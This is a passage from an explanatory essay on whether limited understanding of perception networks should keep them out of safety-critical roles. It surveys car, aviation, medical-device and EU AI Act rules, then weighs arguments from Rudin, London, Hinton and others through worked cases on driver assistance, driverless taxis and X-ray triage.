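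Understanding a model could contribute most to an assurance case by helping to justify applying test results to untested conditions. If engineers could show that a pedestrian detector responds to the shape of a body and ignores the crosswalk, they would have a reason to expect its results on tested streets to carry over to untested ones. No number of test miles provides that reason by itself. The evidence about the curve detectors in InceptionV1 is nearly that strong, but curve detectors are far simpler than a pedestrian detector.

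## What do laws and standards require?

As of December 2026, the rules for perception models in cars, aircraft and hospitals mostly require evidence that the system performs well enough, rather than an account of how the network computes its answers or an explanation that the driver, pilot or doctor can use. Aviation guidance comes closest to requiring the other two.

### ISO standards for cars

Carmakers follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These are voluntary, but they shape what the industry counts as careful engineering. The oldest of the three that matter here, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken chip or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S, up to 3), exposure (E, up to 4) and controllability (C, up to 3, where 3 is hardest for the driver to control). If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table works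 out to simple addition:

| S + E + C | Rating |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management is enough) |
| 7 | A |
| 8 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 10 | D (the strictest) |

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, engineers at Qualcomm, which makes chips for driving systems, give the example of a car that offers hands-off driving only on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, so the car offers to steer there. They rate this hazard 2 for severity, 2 for exposure and 2 for controllability. The ratings add up to 6, which puts the hazard in the QM (quality management) class. Engineers often leave QM components out of further safety analysis.

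A network that misreads a clear image hasn't malfunctioned in this sense, because the chip works and the code runs as written. ISO 21448 covers such cases, where a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as well as hazards from foreseeable misuse by drivers. In the motorway example, severity and controllability are both above zero, so engineers have to assess the remaining risk even though the hazard is rated QM under ISO 26262. They compare that risk with a limit they have justified, for instance that the system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. Abbaspour and colleagues give a sample limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. A car would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without such an event to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

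ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components. Under it, developers write safety requirements for the model, link each one to requirements for the training and test data, and re-approve any modified model before it goes back into use. Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements for the software that decides whether a car is within its operational design domain. For example, the software's accuracy may not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and if its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must start handing over to the driver within 100 milliseconds. Testers could check all nine requirements without knowing what any unit in the network detects.

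Even so, a requirement can easily mean less than it seems to. One of the nine requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications per second, there are 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. If every wrong classification counts separately, the second limit is 1,800 times stricter than the first. The 0.80 threshold is also weak protection against unfamiliar images, since networks are often overconfident about them.

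### United Nations rules and Tesla's European approval

European countries, Japan and many others apply vehicle regulations that they write together in a UN forum. An authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and uses a careful, competent human driver as the benchmark. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible, so much of it concerns keeping the driver attentive and informed about the system's limits. Under both, the authority reviews the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the vehicle's behaviour, but neither regulation requires the manufacturer to explain what a network has learned.

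The main European test of these rules is Tesla's driver assistance system, now sold in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving and formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 under Regulation 171. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that RDW then sealed its safety review as a commercial secret at Tesla's request.

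EU law has an exemption for new technology with functions that existing rules don't cover. If the manufacturer shows at least equivalent safety, one country can grant a provisional approval that others may recognise. Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in approving Tesla's assisted-driving system (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of a committee of member states, which by early December had discussed the system at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting was scheduled for 15 December (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026), when a vote was possible (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

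In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the system may exceed the speed limit. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the margin falls from 50% to 10%, which lowers the highest permitted speed in a 50 km/h zone from 75 to 55 km/h. This limits the car's behaviour without requiring anyone to understand how a network reads road signs, but it still depends on the car reading the sign correctly. If the car misread a 50 km/h sign as 80, it could drive at 88 km/h.

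The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group based in Brussels, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe on the basis of one national decision. The objection is reasonable, but secrecy is a separate problem from the network's opacity. RDW could publish its test results even if nobody understood the network's weights, and outsiders would need access to the approval file to check even a perfectly understood model.

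### United States rules for driverless cars

US carmakers certify that their cars meet federal standards and don't need approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a car turns out to be unsafe. The standards barely address how a driverless car should behave.

In 2026, NHTSA began work on defining "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency is interested because Waymo recently recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, and because Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA will first ask the public and industry for comments, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January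 2029.

It is also removing rules that assume a human driver. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, has questioned the need for mirrors and other manual controls. Popa (2026) points out in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* that the EU, meanwhile, has begun to require a camera that watches the driver. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because the US policy is for driverless cars and the EU requirement is for cars with drivers.

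Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, and US law requires vehicle standards to be in objective terms. A rule requiring somebody to understand the network would be hard to write that way because there is no accepted measure of understanding. The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed raised this problem. A school bus test is much easier to write, but a developer could train a car to pass the published test without making it reliable around school buses in general.

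### Why aviation software rules don't fit learned weights

Aviation has traditionally come closest to requiring developers to understand how their software works. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for software on aircraft, developers of critical software trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirements, so a reviewer can check why any line is there. Developers must also show that their tests exercised the code thoroughly. For the most critical software, this includes showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

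A neural network can comply with the wording of these rules without serving their purpose. The code for a convolution is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and processing a single photograph runs every line of it. But whether the network finds the runway depends on its weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for what it calls learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training process. A requirement to detect runways in rain at dusk, for instance, leads to a requirement for enough suitable images of runways in rain at dusk. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, describes the process as W-shaped. Conventional development is V-shaped: it runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds these steps in the middle:

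1. Check that the data is accurate, plentiful and representative of the conditions of use.
2. Verify the training process as well as the model that comes out of it.
3. Measure the model on data it hasn't seen, and check for overfitting, which means that it has learned the training examples too specifically.
4. Install the model on the aircraft's hardware and confirm that it still has the properties it had in the laboratory.
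5. Confirm that the training and test data stayed separate throughout.

All this assumes that the weights no longer change. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers test the same version that flies. A network that kept learning in flight would have no fixed function to certify, and Flaherty expects the certification process to restrict such designs.

EASA also asks for explainability, with different requirements for different audiences. Pilots need information they can use in time. For example, a landing aid might outline the detected runway on a display and warn when visibility is outside the design domain. This helps the pilot decide whether to land, though it doesn't explain the network's features. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need more detail, including records from which they can reconstruct what happened. According to Flaherty,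 related work on design assurance for neural networks includes evidence of why a model performs as it does. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring an explanation of a network's mechanism, though it falls far short of requiring an analysis of its circuits.

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration is starting with low-risk uses, such as software that advises air traffic controllers on which runways to use.

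The hardware may be harder to certify than the weights. Image networks usually run on graphics processors, whose makers treat much of their design as a trade secret. One such chip has 650 kilobytes of built-in code, and an aircraft developer can't predict how that code will affect the chip's behaviour without the maker's help. Flaherty reports that the current advice is to use programmable chips whose workings developers can document. The rules do penalise opacity here, but manufacturers could remove it by disclosing what they know.

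### How the FDA clears imaging software

Most AI imaging software in the United States goes through Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new kind of device with moderate risk can instead go through De Novo classification and then serve as a predicate for later devices.

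In 2018, the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected more than mild disease in about 87% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in about 90% of the others.

Reviewers also want to know about the algorithm's design, inputs, outputs, training data and limitations. A company can supply all of this even if nobody has examined the features the network learned. For software that helps radiologists find disease, the evidence often includes a study of how well they read scans with and without it.

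One US rule does reward explanations. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. But software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, even if it provides a good explanation for its results.

A known weakness of equivalence is that small losses can accumulate. If reviewers accepted each new product as equivalent with a sensitivity two points below its predicate's, sensitivity could fall ten points over five generations. Reviewers can guard against this by also checking absolute performance.

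Retraining is the other difficulty, because a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, which would discourage a company from correcting a fault quickly. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, and the agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the company specifies which changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and what the risks are. For example, a plan might cover a new type of scanner and require at least 90% sensitivity on 500 of its images with known diagnoses. If a retrained version meets that threshold and passes the plan's other checks, the company can release it to hospitals without another submission. Because the plan relies on testing the new version, nobody has to work out what changed inside the network.

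### The EU AI Act

Of the laws and standards considered here, the EU AI Act has the wording that sounds most like a demand for understanding. Recital 72, part of its explanatory preamble, presents transparency as a response to the "opacity and complexity" of some AI systems. Three articles matter most here for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The developer must provide instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. The instructions must also include information relevant to explaining an output, but only "where applicable".

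The rest of the sentence defines "sufficiently transparent" by what a deployer needs in order to use the output, so the phrase probably doesn't require insight into the network. If a program gives a patient a pneumonia score of 84%, a hospital can interpret the score without knowing which circuits produced it, as long as the hospital knows that about 84 of every 100 similar patients with that score have the disease.

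Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it (as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Knowing a system's limitations means knowing where it fails, which testing can reveal. The requirement may still be hard to meet, because networks often fail on images that people find easy. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A radiologist with too many scans to read may well defer to the software, whatever the instructions say.

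Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must also declare the accuracy in the instructions and take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy, and a figure appropriate for lung scans would probably not suit motorway cameras.

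The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for systems on a separate list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't on that list, so the patient doesn't have this right.

These articles apply directly to medical devices that need assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic imaging software does. For cars and aircraft, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, leaves only a few provisions in force, and Articles 13 to 15 aren't among them. The Act's requirements are supposed to reach these products through future vehicle and aviation rules instead. In aviation, the Commission must take them into account when it writes rules on AI safety components.

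The amendment also redefines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software meant purely for convenience does not meet the first condition. A hands-off steering feature might count as convenience software, but it would probably meet the second condition, since a steering error can kill someone.

None of the three articles applies yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it can then limit the Act's requirements for those products. A company can keep selling new units of a device model that was on the market before the relevant date, unless the design changes significantly. Whether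 retraining counts as such a change will presumably depend on how much it alters the system's behaviour.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. Until they finish, phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" and "appropriate level of accuracy" have little agreed technical meaning. The standards could in principle require more insight than the articles do.

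### Does any regime bar a model that nobody understands?

| Regime | Insight into the model's workings | Explanation for the user | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO standards for cars | Analysis of what could cause errors, without an account of the learned features | Depends on the hazard | Tests against limits that the manufacturer justifies |
| UN vehicle rules | Review of the design and safety documents | What the system can and can't do | Track and road tests |
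| US vehicle rules | None | None specific to AI | Self-certification now, with behaviour tests planned |
| EASA guidance | Some, for engineers, certifiers and investigators | Yes, in a form pilots can use in time | Checks on data, training and the installed model |
| FDA | Description of the algorithm and its training data | Instructions and known limitations | Tests on separate images, often with doctors |
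| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for medical devices | None beyond what deployers need to interpret outputs | Instructions, and information for interpreting outputs | Declared accuracy, robustness and security |

None of these regimes bars a model because its internals are not understood. DO-178C comes closest, as its traceability requirement helped keep neural networks out of critical aircraft functions for years. EASA wrote its guidance to give them a path to approval, which depends on well-documented data, frozen weights and test results, with explanations as supporting evidence.

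## Should limited understanding bar these models from safety-critical roles?

In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords proposed that regulators should be able to insist on more transparent kinds of AI in certain safety-critical fields, even at some cost in accuracy. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, cite the proposal as an example of holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. For perception models, the argument for a bar goes roughly like this:

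1. A model should have a safety-critical role only if there is good reason to expect that it will rarely fail dangerously.
2. Tests alone can't provide a good enough reason, because the model will meet conditions that nobody tested.
3. Only an understanding of how the model works can fill that gap.
4. Nobody understands current perception models well enough to fill it.

If all four premises are true, current perception models shouldn't have safety-critical roles. The premise about current models is hard to deny, since even InceptionV1 remains mostly unexplained. Most people would also accept that a safety-critical role requires good evidence, though they may disagree about whether the model must be nearly perfect or just better than what it replaces. The main dispute is over how much tests can establish, and whether anything besides understanding can make up for what they miss.

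The drawbacks of barring these models depend on what would replace them. If developers could build an equally accurate model that people understood, there would be little reason to accept one that nobody understands.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models that people can follow from the start, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched everything a model computes would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. Saliency maps also don't show how the network uses the pixels they mark. Rudin gives an example in which one photograph's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

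Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. Her best evidence comes from data with meaningful variables, such as the age of a cable. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results helped the team correct problems in the data. Images are harder because a single pixel means little. For computer vision, Rudin claims only that developers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy.

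One such form is the prototype network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built with Rudin to identify 200 species of birds. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7×7 grid, with a list of activations at each position.
2. The program compares each position with stored prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the list of activations from one patch of a training photograph.
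3. For each prototype, it keeps the score of the best-matching position.
4. It adds up the scores for each species, using learned weights, and converts the totals into probabilities.

If z is the list of activations at one position and p is the prototype, the score is

$$\max_{z}\;\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others. With just these two prototypes and those weights, the clay-coloured sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447, or about 3.23, and the Brewer's sparrow would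 get −0.53.

Unlike a saliency map, the comparison with prototypes is part of the calculation that produces the answer. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of similar networks without prototypes, and combining prototype networks roughly matched some of the best models. But they had cropped each photograph around the bird, and a combination is harder to follow, since three networks would have 6,000 prototypes between them. "Comparable" accuracies can also differ by enough to matter on the road. If one detector misses 11 pedestrians in 10,000 and another misses 10, their accuracies differ by 0.01 percentage points, but the first misses 10% more pedestrians.

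Later work raised doubts about what the prototypes mean. A user can follow the comparison and the addition, but the activations still come from an ordinary convolutional network. The user can see that two patches match, but not whether they match in colour, shape or something else. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore shows several patches for each prototype, so that a user might notice, for example, that all of them are the same shade of blue. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a separate method for explaining prototypes, which brings back some of the problem that prototypes were supposed to solve.

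The network's measure of similarity can also differ from a person's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that JPEG compression could drastically lower the similarity score between patches that still looked alike to people. The location of a match can mislead too, because the display highlights a small part of the photograph, while in a network as deep as VGG-16 the receptive field of a central position covers most of the image. The score for a prototype that looks like a bird's head may depend partly on the branch the bird is sitting on.

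Prototype networks are therefore only partly interpretable, and they don't show that developers could replace an opaque pedestrian detector with one that people understand. Rudin's argument better supports a narrower claim, that developers should choose the interpretable model when it performs as well as the opaque one. Even this would affect much of the software around a perception model, including the rules that predicted the woman's path in Tempe, which didn't need to be opaque.

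### Can an explanation make things worse?

Developers can also keep the opaque model and add an explanation to it. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe that they understand the model better. Ghassemi and colleagues agree with Rudin that such explanations can mislead, but they recommend more thorough validation rather than a different kind of model.

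*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a problem for doctors who can't follow a model's reasoning. If a radiologist sees no tumour and the software reports one, the radiologist may have no rational way to resolve the disagreement. This is partly because the radiologist lacks statistics on how such disagreements turned out in the past. If 30% of the patients involved had a tumour, that would be a good reason to order another scan, regardless of what the software responded to in the image.

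But a saliency map that highlights a faint spot could resolve the disagreement in seconds, because the radiologist can look at the spot and judge it. The map is useful here even if it describes the network's computation poorly. It is dangerous, though, to treat a plausible map as evidence that the network is reliable.

### Medicines whose mechanism nobody knew

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 against requiring explanations in medicine. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although nobody is certain why it works. If good evidence of benefit is enough for a drug, it seems it could also be enough for a diagnostic program.

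London also points out that theories have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. London wants hospitals to use a model only for tasks on which researchers have validated it. That validation would include tests on several datasets, a trial against standard care, and further checks after deployment.

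This is a strong objection to the premise that only understanding can fill the gaps in testing. But aspirin also shows how long such a gap can last. Doctors gave it to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. Researchers found the link by comparing patients, not by working out the mechanism, so the case supports long-term monitoring more than it supports requiring understanding. The analogy is weaker for models that change, because every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, whereas a retrained network is more like a new drug.

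Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general account of why opaque systems can deserve trust. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program is a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from four sources:

- checks against known solutions and experimental data
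- tests of whether the results are robust or depend on quirks of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that if a second program explains the first, someone still has to show that the second program is right.

It can be hard to decide which cases a program is reliable on. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector scored much better on a mix of two hospitals' images than on images from either hospital alone, so a doctor needs to know which result applies to the next patient. Reliability alone doesn't settle this, because someone must judge which cases are relevantly similar, and understanding the model is one way to support that judgement. Durán and Jongsma accept that transparency can contribute to the case for reliability in this way.

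They also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction doesn't determine which of them is right.

Another argument for barring these models is that patients are owed reasons, even when a system is reliable. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* argues that medicine involves relationships between people as well as cures, and that an opaque system can leave patients without answers to important questions about their treatment. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors need to explain what the treatment options would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. Such an explanation seems enough for many decisions. The argument is weaker still for self-driving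 cars, because pedestrians have no consultation before crossing and are mainly owed safety.

### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. One was an AI that cured 90% of patients but couldn't explain how it worked, and the other was a human who cured 80%. He asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

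A ban would leave ten more patients in every hundred uncured. Driverless cars are a real example of the same trade-off. If Waymo has correctly estimated how many serious crashes its cars have avoided, keeping them off the road until somebody understood their networks would have done a lot of harm.

But Hinton's question assumes that the patient knows the AI's success rate. The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that it matters who "you" are, since the AI might have learned mostly from white men and do worse for Black people and women. Suppose the AI cures 60% of patients in a group that makes up 20% of the total, and 97.5% of everyone else. Its overall rate is still 90%, but if the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, people in the smaller group should choose the human.

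*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* adds that the best policy depends on whether the two surgeons fail on the same patients. If the AI fails only on patients the human would also fail to cure, everyone should choose the AI. If their failures are unrelated, both would fail on only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of patients, so at least one of them could cure the other 98%. A hospital could approach that figure only if it could tell in advance which surgeon suited which patient.

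Hospitals can look for such differences by comparing outcomes across groups of patients, without knowing how the AI works. That knowledge would help most with patients too rare to appear in the statistics. Assuming success rates that nobody has measured is also risky. The Decoder reports that in 2016 Hinton predicted deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and said there was no need to train new ones. He later said he had been too quick to predict that AI would replace radiologists.

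### Drivers and radiologists are opaque too

In Britain, a learner driver has to read a number plate from 20 metres, pass a theory test and drive for about 40 minutes with an examiner. Radiologists qualify through years of training and exams. Neither process examines how the candidate's visual cortex recognises what it sees, which no neuroscientist could fully explain. Researchers can describe the mechanisms of a convolutional network better than those of the visual cortex, so a rule against opaque perception would seem to exclude people before it excluded these networks.

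In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton disputes the claim that people can explain their visual judgments. He writes a "2" and asks what makes it a two. People can list features, but he can then write another "2" that has none of them. He thinks radiologists have the same difficulty explaining how they read a scan.

Zerilli and colleagues argue against holding machines to a higher standard of explanation than people. The reasons people give for their decisions often leave out the intuitions and first impressions behind them, and people are frequently wrong about their own motives. People accept such reasons because they are useful for discussing and reviewing decisions. Zerilli and colleagues want machines to provide explanations at the same practical level, and they worry that demanding more would exclude the best systems from the fields where they could help most.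 Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people hold algorithms to a higher standard partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. They first argue that some failures can be understood only at the level of design. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, a faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle and an automatic system pushed its nose down. Saying that the system falsely "believed" the nose was too high leaves out the important fact that it relied on a single sensor. Engineers can also inspect and redesign an algorithm much more easily than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that developers should by default meet a higher standard, although large enough drawbacks could override this default.

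Their second argument is that some networks' answers may not have everyday reasons. An answer might depend on a complicated combination of pixel values that doesn't correspond to anything people have a word for. Explaining it in terms of beliefs about legs or fur would then be misleading.

The argument about design is convincing, but it doesn't justify barring opaque networks. The software on the Lion Air aircraft was conventional, and engineers could have seen that it depended on one sensor. The crash shows that people can overlook a fault even in software they can understand. It is a good reason to examine how a perception model fits into the rest of a system, but not to require that someone understand every feature inside the model.

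### Where the comparison breaks down

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people may be just as opaque as AI, but argues that human opacity is less dangerous. The processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much alike in everyone, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data.

A short licensing test works for people because examiners already know a lot about how human vision generalises. If a learner stops for a man in a red coat, the examiner can assume that the learner would also stop for a woman in a blue one. Networks' mistakes have much less in common with people's, so an examiner would learn far less from giving a network the same test. Hill somewhat overstates how diverse networks are, since those trained on similar data often fail on the same images.

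Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet may also all run the same model. If 10,000 cars each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on any given day, and the crashes are unrelated, there will be about one crash a day, and seven or more in a day only about once in 33 years. If all the crashes instead come from one fault, triggered by weather that occurs on one day in 10,000 and affects every car, the average is the same, but all 10,000 cars crash on the same day about once in 27 years, with no crashes in between. A clean record could therefore be much weaker evidence of safety for the fleet than for 10,000 separate drivers. However, the company can correct a known fault in every car at once, whereas it can't retrain every human driver.

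Software updates further weaken the comparison with licences. A company can replace a car's perception model overnight without the owner noticing, and a licence for the old version shouldn't cover the new one. Regulators can require a retest even if nobody understands the model's weights.

Drivers and networks also differ in accountability. A careless driver can lose a licence or go to prison, but punishing a network would achieve nothing, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can be responsible for using AI they don't fully understand, just as they are for MRI scanners. That is reasonable if the doctor has time to question the result and real freedom to reject it, but it is much less fair to a driver who has one second to notice that the software has missed a lorry.

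Giving reasons can also change how people behave. A driver who tells an instructor that she slows down near schools has some motive to do so next time. Producing a saliency map does not change the network's next answer, so the map is weaker evidence about future behaviour than a sincere human explanation can be.

These differences justify asking for more evidence from a network than from a learner driver. Only the difference in how people and networks generalise is a direct reason to ask for an understanding of how the network works. Better testing, staged updates and clear legal responsibility can address much of the rest.

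### When to ask for more understanding

Regulators could require more understanding of a model in some roles than in others, instead of barring all poorly understood models or requiring no understanding at all. They would have most reason to require more when tests cover the conditions of use poorly, a mistake would do irreversible harm, and nothing else would catch the mistake. A model that used a camera to guide a passenger aircraft to the runway, with no pilot and no other navigation system, could meet all three criteria.

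However, a strict requirement for "more understanding" would amount to a ban, and a vague one would encourage companies to submit attractive saliency maps. Robohub describes an effort by the engineering organisation IEEE to define measurable, testable levels of transparency for different audiences. Such levels would at least make clear what a company has to provide.

A workable requirement might be that developers of perception models predict specifically what their models depend on. A developer might claim that its pedestrian detector doesn't rely on crosswalks. An independent tester could then edit crosswalks out of photographs, add them to empty roads, and film people crossing away from crosswalks. Accurate predictions would give some reason to expect similar results on untested streets. If the predictions failed, or the developer couldn't make any, the regulator could restrict the model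 to the conditions that tests had covered. If a role made those restrictions impossible and had no fallback, limited understanding would justify barring the model from it.

### A driver-assistance camera

The same camera and network can call for different treatment depending on their function. With automatic emergency braking, a human is still driving. If the network misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, and the outcome is usually no worse than in a car without the feature. Braking for no reason is a new hazard, but track tests and fleet records can measure how often it happens. Limited understanding of the network is a poor reason to ban the feature if it prevents many more crashes than it causes.

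Hands-off steering relies on the driver to catch the network's mistakes, and people are badly suited to this because the mistakes often come in scenes that look easy. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 92 metres in the three seconds that a distracted driver might need to look up and react. A regulator should test the driver and the software together, and not count the driver as a reliable backup just because the manual requires attention. If the manufacturer knew what the network depends on, it could warn drivers about specific situations. Without that knowledge, it should limit the feature to well-tested roads and check that drivers are watching. If drivers still can't catch the mistakes in time, the feature shouldn't be on the road.

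### A driverless taxi

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, and its mistakes can kill. These facts favour a strict standard but not a bar everywhere, because testing can be very strong in one place and almost absent in another. On the streets where Waymo has a record, it is better evidence of safety than any explanation of a network that researchers could currently give.

A company should have to show the most understanding before its first trips without a safety driver, when there is the least driving evidence. It should be able to explain how its sensors back each other up, what the car does when they disagree, and what caused the worst near misses in testing. It won't be able to explain every feature in its networks. But if a car fails to slow for a school bus and engineers can't find out why, they don't know which other situations might cause the same failure. The company should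 then suspend driving where its cars could meet school buses until it has found the cause or thoroughly tested a correction.

### A triage tool for X-rays

A triage tool moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still reads all of them. Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting, five of them urgent, and the radiologist reads ten an hour. In random order, urgent patients wait about five hours on average. Now suppose the tool flags 20 X-rays, including four of the urgent ones. Those four patients wait about an hour on average, and the urgent patient the tool missed waits about six. The average for the five falls to about two hours, but the missed patient waits about an hour longer than in random order.

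The hospital can reduce that risk by setting a maximum wait for every X-ray, which doesn't require understanding the network. It should also test the tool on its own scanners and on patients who haven't yet been treated, in case the network has learned to detect the chest tubes used to treat collapsed lungs instead of the collapsed lungs themselves. With those precautions and a radiologist reading every image, there is little reason to bar the tool.

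If the hospital starts using the same network to send patients home without a radiologist reading their X-rays, a missed tumour might go unnoticed for months. Good results from triage wouldn't justify this use, because they depended partly on the radiologists. The hospital should keep radiologists reading the X-rays until it has much stronger evidence about missed cases, including those involving rare diseases and unusual patients.
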